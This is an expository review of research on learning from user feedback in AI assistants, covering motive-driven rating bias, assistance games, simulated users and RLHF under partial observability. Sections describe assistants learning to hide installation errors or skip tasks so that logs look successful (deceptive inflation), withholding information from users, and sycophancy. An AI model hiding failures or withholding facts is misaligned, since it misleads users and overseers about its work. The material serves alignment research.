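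Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference in the two experiments that tested it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 98–99% of participants knew it was an AI anyway, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Telling users something about the system can change their feedback only if it changes what they believe.

We shouldn't call all of these changes bias. The statements in the 2023 study didn't describe the chatbot's real motives, so any effect they had on how people judged the same advice was an error. The warnings in the 2026 experiments were true, and learning that a chatbot has instructions to persuade is a good reason to think less of its answers, because a user can't easily tell whether it has left out inconvenient facts. The informed users may have given the more accurate ratings.

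### When a motive changes the ranking

If a belief about motive adds the same amount to every rating, it cancels out when we compare two answers from one model. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found this pattern with fixed texts. Participants read answers to medical questions written by a physician or a chatbot, with author labels that were sometimes false. They rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, and they rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic than the physician's under either label. The label didn't reliably change this gap. But the study didn't vary the author's motive.

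Motive is harder to cancel out because users also infer it from the answer itself, which is called goal attribution, so *m* differs between answers. In the earlier example, a clarifying question lowered the trusting programmer's confidence that the assistant was careful by about 8 percentage points and the suspicious one's by 15. Suppose full confidence adds 10 points to a rating, and partial confidence adds proportionally less. The question then loses 0.8 points with the first programmer and 1.5 with the second. An edit that careful and stalling assistants are equally likely to make loses nothing. If the question and the edit are about equally useful, suspicion alone can determine which ranks higher, even though both come from the same model.

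In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the more sycophantic advisers as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or a language model. A flattering answer could therefore get higher ratings both because it is pleasant and because it makes the assistant seem well-meaning. This is only a correlation, and advisers may have agreed more with people who trusted them from the start.

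The distortion can be larger when users' ratings are compared between models, because the models may have different reputations. If a company announces a new version as more caring, that version's ratings may rise even if its answers are no better. Hiding which version wrote an answer removes the effect of the announcement, but not the effect of motives users read into the answer.

### Credit for luck

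People also judge an agent by how things turned out. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) imagine two equally able students who get identical advice from an imperfect literature-search tool. One happens to follow the good suggestions and gets a better grade. The researchers expect that student to rate the tool more highly.

To test this, they reanalysed two earlier experiments with a simulated robot. The robot entered a building, assessed whether it was dangerous and advised the participant whether to put on protective gear. The participant then decided whether to follow the advice, and anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game. The robot's correct and incorrect recommendations followed a fixed script, so participants with the same version got different outcomes only because they made different decisions.

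Afterwards, participants rated the robot's benevolence from 1 to 7 on items such as whether it was concerned about their welfare. Gurney and colleagues predicted this rating from the share of correct choices, controlling for how often the participant had followed the robot and which version they had. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher in the first experiment (199 people, 24 choices each) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people, 45 choices each). Results for the robot's integrity and ability were weaker and differed between the experiments.

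This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Mood could explain the correlation, as could people's preference for blaming the robot rather than themselves. Participants who worked out when the robot was wrong may also have made better choices and thought better of a robot they understood.

For developers, crediting the agent for luck is the least worrying of the three effects. Luck averages out as noise unless it is correlated with which answer the user got, in which case it biases the ratings. For example, if an assistant gives short answers to experts and long ones to beginners, and experts more often make an answer work, the short answers will look better than they are. Similarly, a new version will get credit for its users' skill if the most skilled users adopt it first. Assigning answers or versions at random fixes both problems, but it doesn't fix steering or reactions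 to motive, because those depend on what the user thinks of the answer or the system after receiving it.

### From music players and early chatbots to current assistants

The listeners in the music experiment expected recommendations within minutes, but a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer usually helps train a model that millions of people share, so one user's vote changes almost nothing for that user. The strategic formula therefore predicts little steering through ratings, except when an assistant remembers or adapts to its user. Typed follow-ups do affect the next answer, so chat users probably steer most often through those.

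The people who most try to steer an algorithm may also give the most feedback. When promised recommendations, listeners who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes, while the others gave only 1.5 more. If assistants are similar, a programmer who uses one all day has more to gain from training it than an occasional user does. Cen and colleagues caution that they told listeners how the algorithm learned, which people normally have to guess, and that results may differ in higher-stakes settings.

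The effect found in the study of primed motives still runs in the same direction, but it is probably smaller now. The manipulative statement lowered GPT-3's perceived trustworthiness by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, while the warning banners of 2026 lowered trust by less than half of that. The banners were milder, but users have also changed. More than half of Smith and colleagues' participants used AI daily or almost daily, and someone with months of experience has less reason to be swayed by a single sentence. But beliefs formed through experience are probably firmer, and a developer can't remove them by changing a banner.

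The chatbot experiments also relied on questionnaires that paid participants filled in after a whole conversation, whereas a thumbs-up is a quick reaction to one answer. In a more direct test, researchers would show people the same two answers, one friendlier than the other, and count the thumbs-ups. They would tell half the people that the developer had trained the assistant to please and the other half that the developer had trained it to be accurate. If both answers lost the same amount of approval in the first group, developers could still trust comparisons within one model. If the friendlier answer lost more, the ranking would depend on what users believe about the assistant's training.

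## Does mutual modelling make feedback more informative or more fragile?

Users judge an assistant partly by what they think it is trying to do. An assistant can likewise interpret a reaction using a model of the user who gave it. In mutual modelling, each side acts on a model of the other, including the other's model of them. If the two models match, the assistant can learn as much from one correction as it otherwise would from seven, but a mismatch can make it sure of the wrong thing, which is usually worse than staying unsure.

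### Assistance games

Researchers study mutual modelling with assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one objective that only the human knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define such a game by:

- the states *s* of the world;
- the actions *a*ᴴ of the human and *a*ᴿ of the machine;
- the possible goals θ, one of which is drawn at the start and shown only to the human;
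- the reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players receive;
- a discount factor γ.

Both players try to maximise

*J* = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ)].

The human can choose actions based on θ, while the machine can base its choices only on what both have done so far. In a coding task, θ might be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

In this game, a thumbs-up is evidence about θ but adds nothing to the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since fooling the user raises approval without raising *J*. That would address much of the concern about influence in the third view. But the goal stays fixed throughout the game, so the definition doesn't cover a programmer whose assistant gradually talks her out of wanting tests.

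### Literal and teaching players

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe mutual modelling as a ladder with four levels:

- **H0, the literal human,** works towards the goal as if alone.
- **R1, the literal machine,** assumes that the human is H0 and infers the goal by Bayes' rule, as in inverse reinforcement learning.
- **H2, the teaching human,** predicts how R1 will respond to each action and picks the action with the best joint result.
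- **R3, the teaching-aware machine,** assumes that the human is H2 and interprets each action accordingly.

Researchers call H2 "pedagogic" and R3 "pragmatic". Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner, which treats praise as a message, rests on an assumption similar to R3's.

Suppose a programmer starts editing a file, and the assistant has to work out whether she wants to fix one function or restyle the whole file. Suppose also that 20% of programmers want the fix and 80% want to restyle. A programmer who wants the fix edits only inside the function. One who wants to restyle has to edit everything anyway, so if she is literal, each of her edits is equally likely to fall inside or outside the function.

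Her first edit is inside the function. A literal assistant gives the fix a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and restyling a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it puts the chance of a fix at 33%. Every further edit inside the function doubles the odds of a fix, so the chance reaches 50% after two edits, 67% after three and 97% after seven.

A teaching programmer who wants to restyle would start outside the function, because that rules out the fix at once and takes no extra work. A teaching-aware assistant accounts for this, so it treats a first edit inside the function as proof that she wants the fix. Even if it allowed for 1% of restyling programmers forgetting to start outside, one edit inside the function would raise its probability that she wants the fix to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96%.

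### A guarantee after one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a literal machine can have worse problems than being slow. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one block before the robot adds the last. A squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall L needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

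If the robot's initial belief in the squat shape is *b*, then its belief after the person places a block at the side is

2*b*/(1 + *b*).

With *b* = 0.2 this is 33%, as with the programmer, but here the robot has to place the last block straight away. It puts the block on top, which completes the L. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, which also completes the L. So whenever *b* is below a third, someone who wants the squat shape can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person can't correct it in time. Assuming people are more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational literal builder.

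The method predicts what a teaching human would do by working out how R1 would respond to each placement. If R1 always chose its best response, someone who wanted the L would get it whichever block she placed first, so she would have no reason to signal. The method therefore assumes she plans for a robot that sometimes picks the worse action.

With the amount of randomness used for the paper's main comparison and *b* = 0.2, this robot would respond correctly to a block on top 88% of the time. After a block at the side, it would complete the L only 66% of the time. Someone who wants the L therefore starts on top, which is worth 1.76 points on average, compared with 1.32 for starting at the side. Someone who wants the squat shape starts at the side, which is worth 0.68 to her, compared with −0.24 for starting on top. Because each goal now has its own first move, R3 can identify the goal from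 that move whatever its initial belief, as long as it hadn't ruled the goal out.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 play the whole game as well as any pair could if two conditions hold. First, every goal must have a first move that a teaching human would choose for that goal and no other. Second, that move must leave the pair able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Checking these conditions and computing the strategies takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. Solving assistance games in general is intractable because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe.

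The evidence consists of a proof and a computed example, and neither involved human builders. The conditions are also hard for user feedback to meet. Each goal needs its own signal, so one press of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can distinguish at most two goals. A typed sentence can distinguish many more, so this kind of reasoning can help more with corrections than with ratings.

### When the models don't match

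The guarantee holds for people who really do teach. In the programming example, the assistant's best guess after one edit is right this often:

| | Literal programmers | Teaching programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |
| Teaching-aware assistant | 60% | 100% |

The literal assistant guesses "restyle" after any first edit, so it is right about the 80% of programmers who want that. The teaching-aware assistant is always right about programmers who teach. With literal programmers, it misreads the 40% who want to restyle but happen to start inside the function, and it is almost certain of its wrong guess each time.

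*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that this asymmetry is general. A teaching-aware machine with a literal human does worse than a literal machine with a teaching human. We can see why from the definitions. If *V*(machine, human) is the expected reward of a pair, then

*V*(R3, H0) ≤ *V*(R1, H0) ≤ *V*(R1, H2).

The left-hand inequality holds because no machine can do better with a literal human than R1 does. The right-hand inequality holds because H2 chooses her actions to get the best result from R1. In the example, the three values are 60%, 80% and 80%.

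The theorem compares pairs with different humans, but developers can choose only the machine, so they need to know what share of their users teach. If that share is *t*, the teaching-aware assistant is right 60% + 40% × *t* of the time, which beats the literal assistant's 80% only if more than half of users teach. A developer who knows nothing about *t* has a reason to prefer the literal assistant, because its worst case is better. An assistant that allowed for a mixture of both types of user would do at least as well as either assistant, but only with a good estimate of *t*.

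Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a teaching-aware robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it reacts more strongly to what they do. This is true in their blocks example. People can never get the squat shape from the literal robot, but they can get either shape from R3 once they know its rule. Someone who doesn't know the rule, however, may start an L at the side and end up with the squat shape. R3's approach therefore suits experienced users better than beginners, and it suits assistants whose behaviour stays the same long enough for users to learn it. An assistant that changes every few hours, as Composer can, is harder to learn.

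Some users fit neither model. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who act sensibly on faulty memories and so appear irrational. In simulations, they estimated how forgetful a user was from fewer than 100 observed steps, but they had to specify the kind of forgetting in advance.

### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

*AssistanceZero* offers the best evidence on how much the choice of human model matters. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their algorithm learns to predict both the blueprint and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to plan.

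To train the assistant, they needed a simulated person. They tried eight:

- Two maximised reward, using the standard algorithms PPO and AlphaZero.
- Three imitated recordings of five people, who built houses alone in half of the 18 sessions and with an expert human assistant in the other half.
- Three combined this imitation with some planning, a method known as piKL.

Results for the reward-maximising models, and for the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings, were:

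| Human model | Prediction error on real people building alone | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. The reward-maximising models build far better than people do and predict their actions badly. The imitation model predicts them best, but its small errors accumulate and slow it down.

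Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. A likely reason is that an assistant trained with perfect builders takes every misplaced block as part of the plan. Another possible reason is that perfect builders leave an assistant little to do.

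Sixteen people then tested the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table. Each built the same house four times: alone, with this assistant, with another trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

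Here a small correction had a large and accurate effect, which is what proponents of the message view hope for. The assistant didn't have to assume that people were literal or that they were teaching, because its human model came partly from recordings of real people. However, the ranking of the eight models comes from simulation, since real people tested only one of the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game. The study therefore supports learning human models from data more strongly than it supports replacing RLHF.

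### Users adapt to the help

Recordings of people are useful only while people keep behaving the same way, and giving them an assistant can change what they do. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, studied systems that combine a person's steering with a computer's. Such a system guesses the person's goal from the steering, then moves according to

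γ × (person's input) + (1 − γ) × (computer's input),

where γ is the person's share of control. The guess normally relies on how people steer without help.

Twenty-four people played a game in which they moved a spiked ball to pop bubbles. They played once with full control (γ = 1), once with half (γ = 0.5) and once with none (γ = 0), when their key presses only told the system which bubble they seemed to want. They popped more bubbles the more help they had, and afterwards they described quite different strategies:

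| Strategy, out of 24 people | Full control | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific tactics, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Random key presses | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Little input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Recordings of the key presses supported these accounts, showing that people changed direction less when they had more help. Ten people reported pressing keys at random when they had no direct control, but the system still treated each press as evidence of what they wanted. This problem wouldn't have been visible from the score, which was at its highest.

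In a second study, passers-by used a robot arm to pick up cups of candy while "assistance" pulled the arm towards the wrong places. The 30 participants succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, when they had half of the control, and each succeeded at least once in eight attempts. They improved slightly with practice. Some began by moving the arm around to see how it responded. A system that treats every movement as a sign of the person's goal would misinterpret these tests, as a chat assistant would if it treated a trick question as a sign of real interest.

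Most participants in both studies were students, and the tasks were simple enough to learn in minutes. As Aronson and Short acknowledge, people may not adapt as well to more complex systems. In the Minecraft recordings, the effect of having help looks small. When tested on people with an assistant, an imitation model trained on people building alone had a prediction error of 2.15, compared with 2.06 for one trained on people with an assistant. But those people had only just started working with their assistant. A programmer who has used one for a year may have stopped spelling out details that it usually gets right, and an assistant trained on older conversations could take her short request to mean that she doesn't care about those details.

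### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide something

In the games so far, the human sees everything that happens. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of it. What the human observes, *o*ᴴ, has the probability

*O*ᴴ(*o*ᴴ | *s*′, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ),

where *s*′ is the new state of the world and *a*ᴬ is the assistant's action. Since *a*ᴬ appears in the formula, the assistant can affect what the human gets to see. Even an assistant that shares the human's goal may have a reason to limit it.

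One reason an assistant might hide information from a user is to learn her preferences. Suppose a programmer has to choose between a fast library and a readable one. Benchmarks show that the fast one is much better for today's job, so if she saw them she would choose it whatever her taste, and the assistant would learn nothing about her preferences. Without the benchmarks, she would choose by taste. If hiding them lowers the shared reward by 4 points today, but knowing her taste raises it by 1 point on each of the next ten tasks, an assistant that maximises the shared reward will hide them. It could get the same information by asking her which she prefers, so this reason disappears if users can state their preferences easily.

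Another reason for an assistant to withhold information is to prevent mistakes. Assistance-game researchers often assume that people choose the worse of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference in value. Suppose fix A is better than fix B by 3 points on half of all jobs and by 7 on the rest. If the assistant tells the programmer the gap each time, she makes more mistakes on the close calls and loses an average of 0.074 points per job. If it tells her only that the average gap is 5, she loses 0.033. Withholding the individual gaps therefore more than halves her losses, provided that she does make mistakes in this way. If she doesn't, the assistant has withheld information without helping her, and she can't object because she doesn't know that anything is missing.

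### Can people fill in what an assistant leaves out?

An assistant can also omit information because it expects the user to infer it, which is teaching with the roles reversed. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people make such inferences. Their 114 participants watched 24 constantly changing numbers for four drones and had to click on any number that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing told them about either 75% or 30% of the coming problems.

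About half of the participants had an assistant that announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. The others had a planner that used a model of what they already knew. If the briefing had warned of trouble with drone 3's battery, the planner could just say "battery low" and use the time saved for something else. The participant then had to work out which problem was meant from the message and the briefing, much as R3 works out a teaching human's goal.

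After a shortened alert, people's first click was correct 92.7% of the time, while the rate for someone relying on the words alone would have been 29%. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem that the alert referred to in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for the planner's full alerts. They clicked about half a second sooner after the start of a shortened alert than after the start of a full one. They were slower when measured from the end of the alert, so the inference took time, but less than the shortening saved.

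People with the planner caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. They also rated their assistant helpful in more scenes (92.9% against 83.8%) and didn't report finding the task more demanding. The benefit was largest after the less informative briefings (86.0% against 74.5%), and after the fuller briefings the difference was too small to be reliable. Earlier models had predicted a larger benefit after fuller briefings, since people who know more can fill in more. The planner seems to have helped mainly by using its time better. It mentioned 94% of the problems that the briefings had left out, compared with 38% for the other assistant.

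These results show that people can cooperate with an assistant whose model of them is accurate. The researchers used briefings to control what participants knew, so the planner had unusually good information about them. They didn't test what happens if the planner wrongly assumes that someone knows about drone 3. The planner also chose which problems to mention, when and in how much detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the shorter alerts.

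People may not cooperate equally with every machine, either. Das and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants inferred less from an ambiguous message when told it came from ChatGPT than when they thought a person had written it, although they considered ChatGPT very capable.

### Training and testing with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants the way they trained their Minecraft helper. One language model would simulate a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help, and another model would judge the result against the task description, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. But the assistant would also learn its model of people from the language model that simulated the user.

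Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, show how much the choice of model to play the user can matter. They generated 23,400 conversations between language models playing users with different personalities and language models playing assistants with different styles. They then counted the user messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" These made up 17.8% to 52.9% of user messages depending on which model played the user, but only 32.2% to 35.4% depending on which model played the assistant.

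The effect of personality also depended on which model played the user. Describing the user as anxious about relationships raised the share by 24 percentage points with Claude Haiku 5.5, but by only 1.6 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. Giving the assistant a memory of personal facts raised the share by 9.2 points when GPT-6.1 Sol played the user, often asking how the assistant knew these facts. It did not raise the share with OSim-8B, a model trained specifically to simulate people. Developers' conclusions about how users respond to memory could therefore depend on which simulator they use.

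Users also influenced the assistant more than it influenced them. After a user's message that treated the assistant as having a mind, the assistant was 10.9 points more likely to present itself as having one. After the assistant presented itself that way, the user was only 2.1 points more likely to treat it as having a mind. Some of this difference arises because users ask questions like "What do you think?", which invite a reply that starts with "I think".

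An instruction to be sycophantic made the assistants talk much more as if they had minds, but it raised simulated users' attributions of mind by only about 1 point. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that real users would be equally unaffected, citing a study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to people than to simulated users. Their measure also covers only what users write, which may differ from what they believe, and no conversation lasted longer than ten exchanges.

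They recommend reporting results separately for each user model. It would be reasonable to extend this to training by copying the Minecraft experiment, with one assistant trained on each simulated user and tested with all the others. An assistant that helps only the simulator it trained with has probably learned that simulator's habits. An assistant that passes the test could still fail with real users, because all the simulators could share a mistake about people. Laidlaw and colleagues could measure such mistakes because they had recordings of real builders. Developers of chat assistants would need recent conversations with real users.

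## What can be learned when the user is wrong about what happened?

In 2017, Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because they thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré point out that this approval was still informative. The evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball and were wrong only about whether it had. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could credit their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

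Users of AI assistants often judge an assistant's work without seeing everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users, who can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on. Coding assistants run commands in the background, and few people read the full log.

### Hiding failures and showing off successes

Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF learns from people who see only part of what happened. Such people can't react to the true value *G* of the assistant's behaviour. They react to its apparent value, which averages over everything that might have happened:

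*G*_obs = Σ *B*(what happened | what the user saw) × *G*(what happened)

*B* is the probability the user gives to each possibility. Training then favours the policy with the highest average *G*_obs, whatever its average *G*.

In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards, and the user sees only a log. The assistant can make the command hide error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, and the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

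Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 (because nobody knows to fix it), and not trying 0. Installing with errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average, while hiding them is worth −0.5. But a user who thinks there is a 30% chance that an empty log hides a failure, rather than no attempt, values that log at −2.1, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.95. Training will favour hiding errors unless the user puts that chance above 5/7, or about 71%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their version of the example, the agents' behaviour switched where the theory predicted.

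Deceptive inflation occurs when users overestimate the assistant's work by a larger amount, which makes the work look better. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The opposite problem arises when success is silent. An assistant installing NumPy, a Python library, can do it quietly, so that only errors appear in the log, or produce a long log that the user would rather not read. It can also skip the job, which leaves the same empty log as a quiet success. Suppose that 80% of attempts succeed, that a quiet success is worth 10 and one with a long log 8, and that failing and skipping are worth 0. The apparent values depend on how sure the user is that an empty log means success:

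| | True value | Apparent value, user 90% sure | Apparent value, user 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Install with a long log | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Skip the job | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Feedback from a trusting user teaches the assistant to skip the installation, while feedback from a sceptical user teaches it to produce long logs. A quiet installation never looks best to the user, however much they trust the assistant, because skipping the installation leaves the same log with no risk of a visible error.

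Lang and colleagues call the long log overjustification, meaning that the assistant corrects the user's low opinion of its work but does the work less well as a result. They compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but uses the whole hour to show how much they did.

They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't actually the best, it must show at least one of these two faults compared with the best policy. Apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference must be larger for a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, so users must overestimate that policy more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

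It also assumes that users' beliefs don't keep up with the assistant's behaviour. If users knew exactly how often an assistant hides failures, and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would match on average. Experience should therefore help users somewhat, although their expectations may come from an earlier version.

### Recovering values from mistaken feedback

If developers know what users believed, they can try to work backwards to what users value. With two features, Lang and Forré's model gives

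feedback = *b*₁*r*₁ + *b*₂*r*₂,

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the amounts of each feature that the user believes are present, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the values the developer wants to find.

Suppose a programmer cares whether code works (*r*₁ = 6) and whether it has a security hole (*r*₂ = −10). She rates three programs:

| Program | What it has | What she believes it has | Her feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
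| A | Works | Works | 6 |
| B | Works, security hole | Works, security hole | −4 |
| C | Works, security hole | Works | 6 |

Her reaction to A shows that *r*₁ is 6. Her reaction to B gives 6 + *r*₂ = −4, so *r*₂ is −10. The developer can now correctly score program C at −4, even though she rated it 6. Training on her rating would have rewarded the security hole.

Without program B, the developer can't determine *r*₂, because every remaining reaction fits *r*₂ = −10, *r*₂ = 0 and *r*₂ = +10. Thousands more ratings won't help if the user never notices a security hole. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the set of possibilities that the feedback can't rule out. In their own coding example, one of these possibilities rewards vulnerable code.

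Ambiguity also remains if she notices both features but always believes they come together. If she assumes all code with tests works and all code without tests doesn't, her feedback reveals only the combined value of tests and working code. To separate the two values, the developer needs two reactions in which the amounts she believed were present are in different proportions. With more features, it is enough if every combination that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed were present.

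This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it depends on what the user believes, not on what is true. If she wrongly suspected a hole in safe code and gave it −4, her score would reveal how much she dislikes holes just as well as program B would. Outside knowledge can also fill gaps. In an example about children's stories, Lang and Forré recover how much a child likes scary stories without showing her one, because they assume that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

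Lang and colleagues tried a similar correction on their two installation examples, using a simulated user whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour in all four settings, while the corrected version produced the right one in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so it was impossible to tell from the feedback how much the user valued each case. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error about the user's beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered values.

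### Covering models

No developer has a complete list of the concepts a user judges by. Lang and Forré therefore consider a substitute called a covering model, which can express every combination of values and feedback that the user's real concepts and beliefs allow. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that fit the feedback will score every behaviour correctly, even if the developers don't know how the user thinks. But a covering model can't have less ambiguity than a model of the user's real concepts and beliefs, and it may have more.

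An example with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid illustrates this. The evaluator sees the grid from one side, so she can tell left from right but not up from down. She thinks only about whether the hand presses the button while on it, next to it or diagonally across from it. The developers' model lists all 16 arrangements of hand and button but assumes that rotating or mirroring the scene doesn't change its value. This model covers hers, and her feedback is enough to determine the values. Without the symmetry assumption, her feedback would not be enough. The developers could raise the value of one arrangement and lower that of its mirror image by the same amount, and the model would predict the same feedback because the two look identical to her.

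For real assistants, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the list of features. One version of the model would read the full record of what the assistant did. A second version would read only what the user saw and imitate what the user believed about it. Developers would fit a scoring rule to the feedback using the second version's features, then apply the same rule to the first version's features.

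This is difficult because the imitator has to miss exactly what the user misses. Lang and Forré consider prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. But a model can represent a fact internally even when its output contradicts that fact. If the imitator noticed the security hole in program C, the scoring rule would count the programmer's approval in favor of code with a hole. Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary, and their paper is purely theoretical.

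### Learning every night from the day's customers

*Learning through Discernment*, by Sirisilp Kongsilp, examines what happens when mistaken reactions accumulate. Two small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge chose the attempts worth learning from, and each night the model trained on them. The study covers 127 of these runs, or "lives", some as long as a year.

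Kongsilp used several kinds of judge. One used the true outcome, which a deployed system usually wouldn't know. Another was a separate small model that read users' reactions. It saw the request, the user's next message and whether the user had, for example, left or repeated the request, but never the assistant's work. This model was frozen, meaning it didn't train during a life, so the assistant couldn't make it more lenient.

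Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. An early version of the reader scored politeness as approval. One shopper wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the reader gave this the top score. Three of the five lives with this reader collapsed after learning from such thanks on the first night.

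Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. After two weeks, four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by lives judged by the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The new version accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used. This may partly explain the decline, but the study does not establish the cause.

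Better reading of reactions thus helped for a while when users knew the outcome, but it didn't help on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the customer. The customer can't see the database that records whether a booking has changed. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, and thanked the assistant warmly even though it hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly saw that the customer was satisfied, so it accepted the failed conversation as a lesson. Only 89 of the 444 conversations that the reader accepted across all lives on this benchmark had succeeded, so 80% of the lessons came from failures.

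The reader judged the customers' satisfaction correctly, but that satisfaction was weak evidence about the state of the database. In airline conversations recorded before any learning, the reader found approval after 6% of successful tasks and 30% of failed ones. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require a refusal, which customers rarely like. Approval in these conversations was therefore evidence of failure, whereas label-cleaning methods such as CleanRM require it to be evidence of success. In retail, approval followed 50% of successes and 6% of failures. These percentages are rough, since the reader found only 34 approvals in all 292 conversations.

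Training on these lessons hurt the larger model most. Its success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% over 30 days, but rose from 28% to 35% when the true outcome was the judge. Over all tasks, its success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell with the true outcome as judge, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because most of those lessons came from airline tasks. With only three lives per condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The smaller model declined less with the reader as judge (21% to 15%) than with the true outcome (21% to 13%).

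Kongsilp compared 97 WebShop lives after two weeks to see what predicts success. Lives with a larger share of failures among their lessons scored worse, with a Spearman correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite). This is partly circular, because a life that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. Leaving out the lives judged by the true outcome also weakens the correlation to −0.61.

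The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all lives started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives that used a reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that life never learned from anything.

All the users were simulated, and the study has a single author, who also designed the WebShop user. The WebShop models also learned little beyond finishing the purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check the results, but similar experiments with larger models and real customers could turn out differently.

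### Feedback after the outcome

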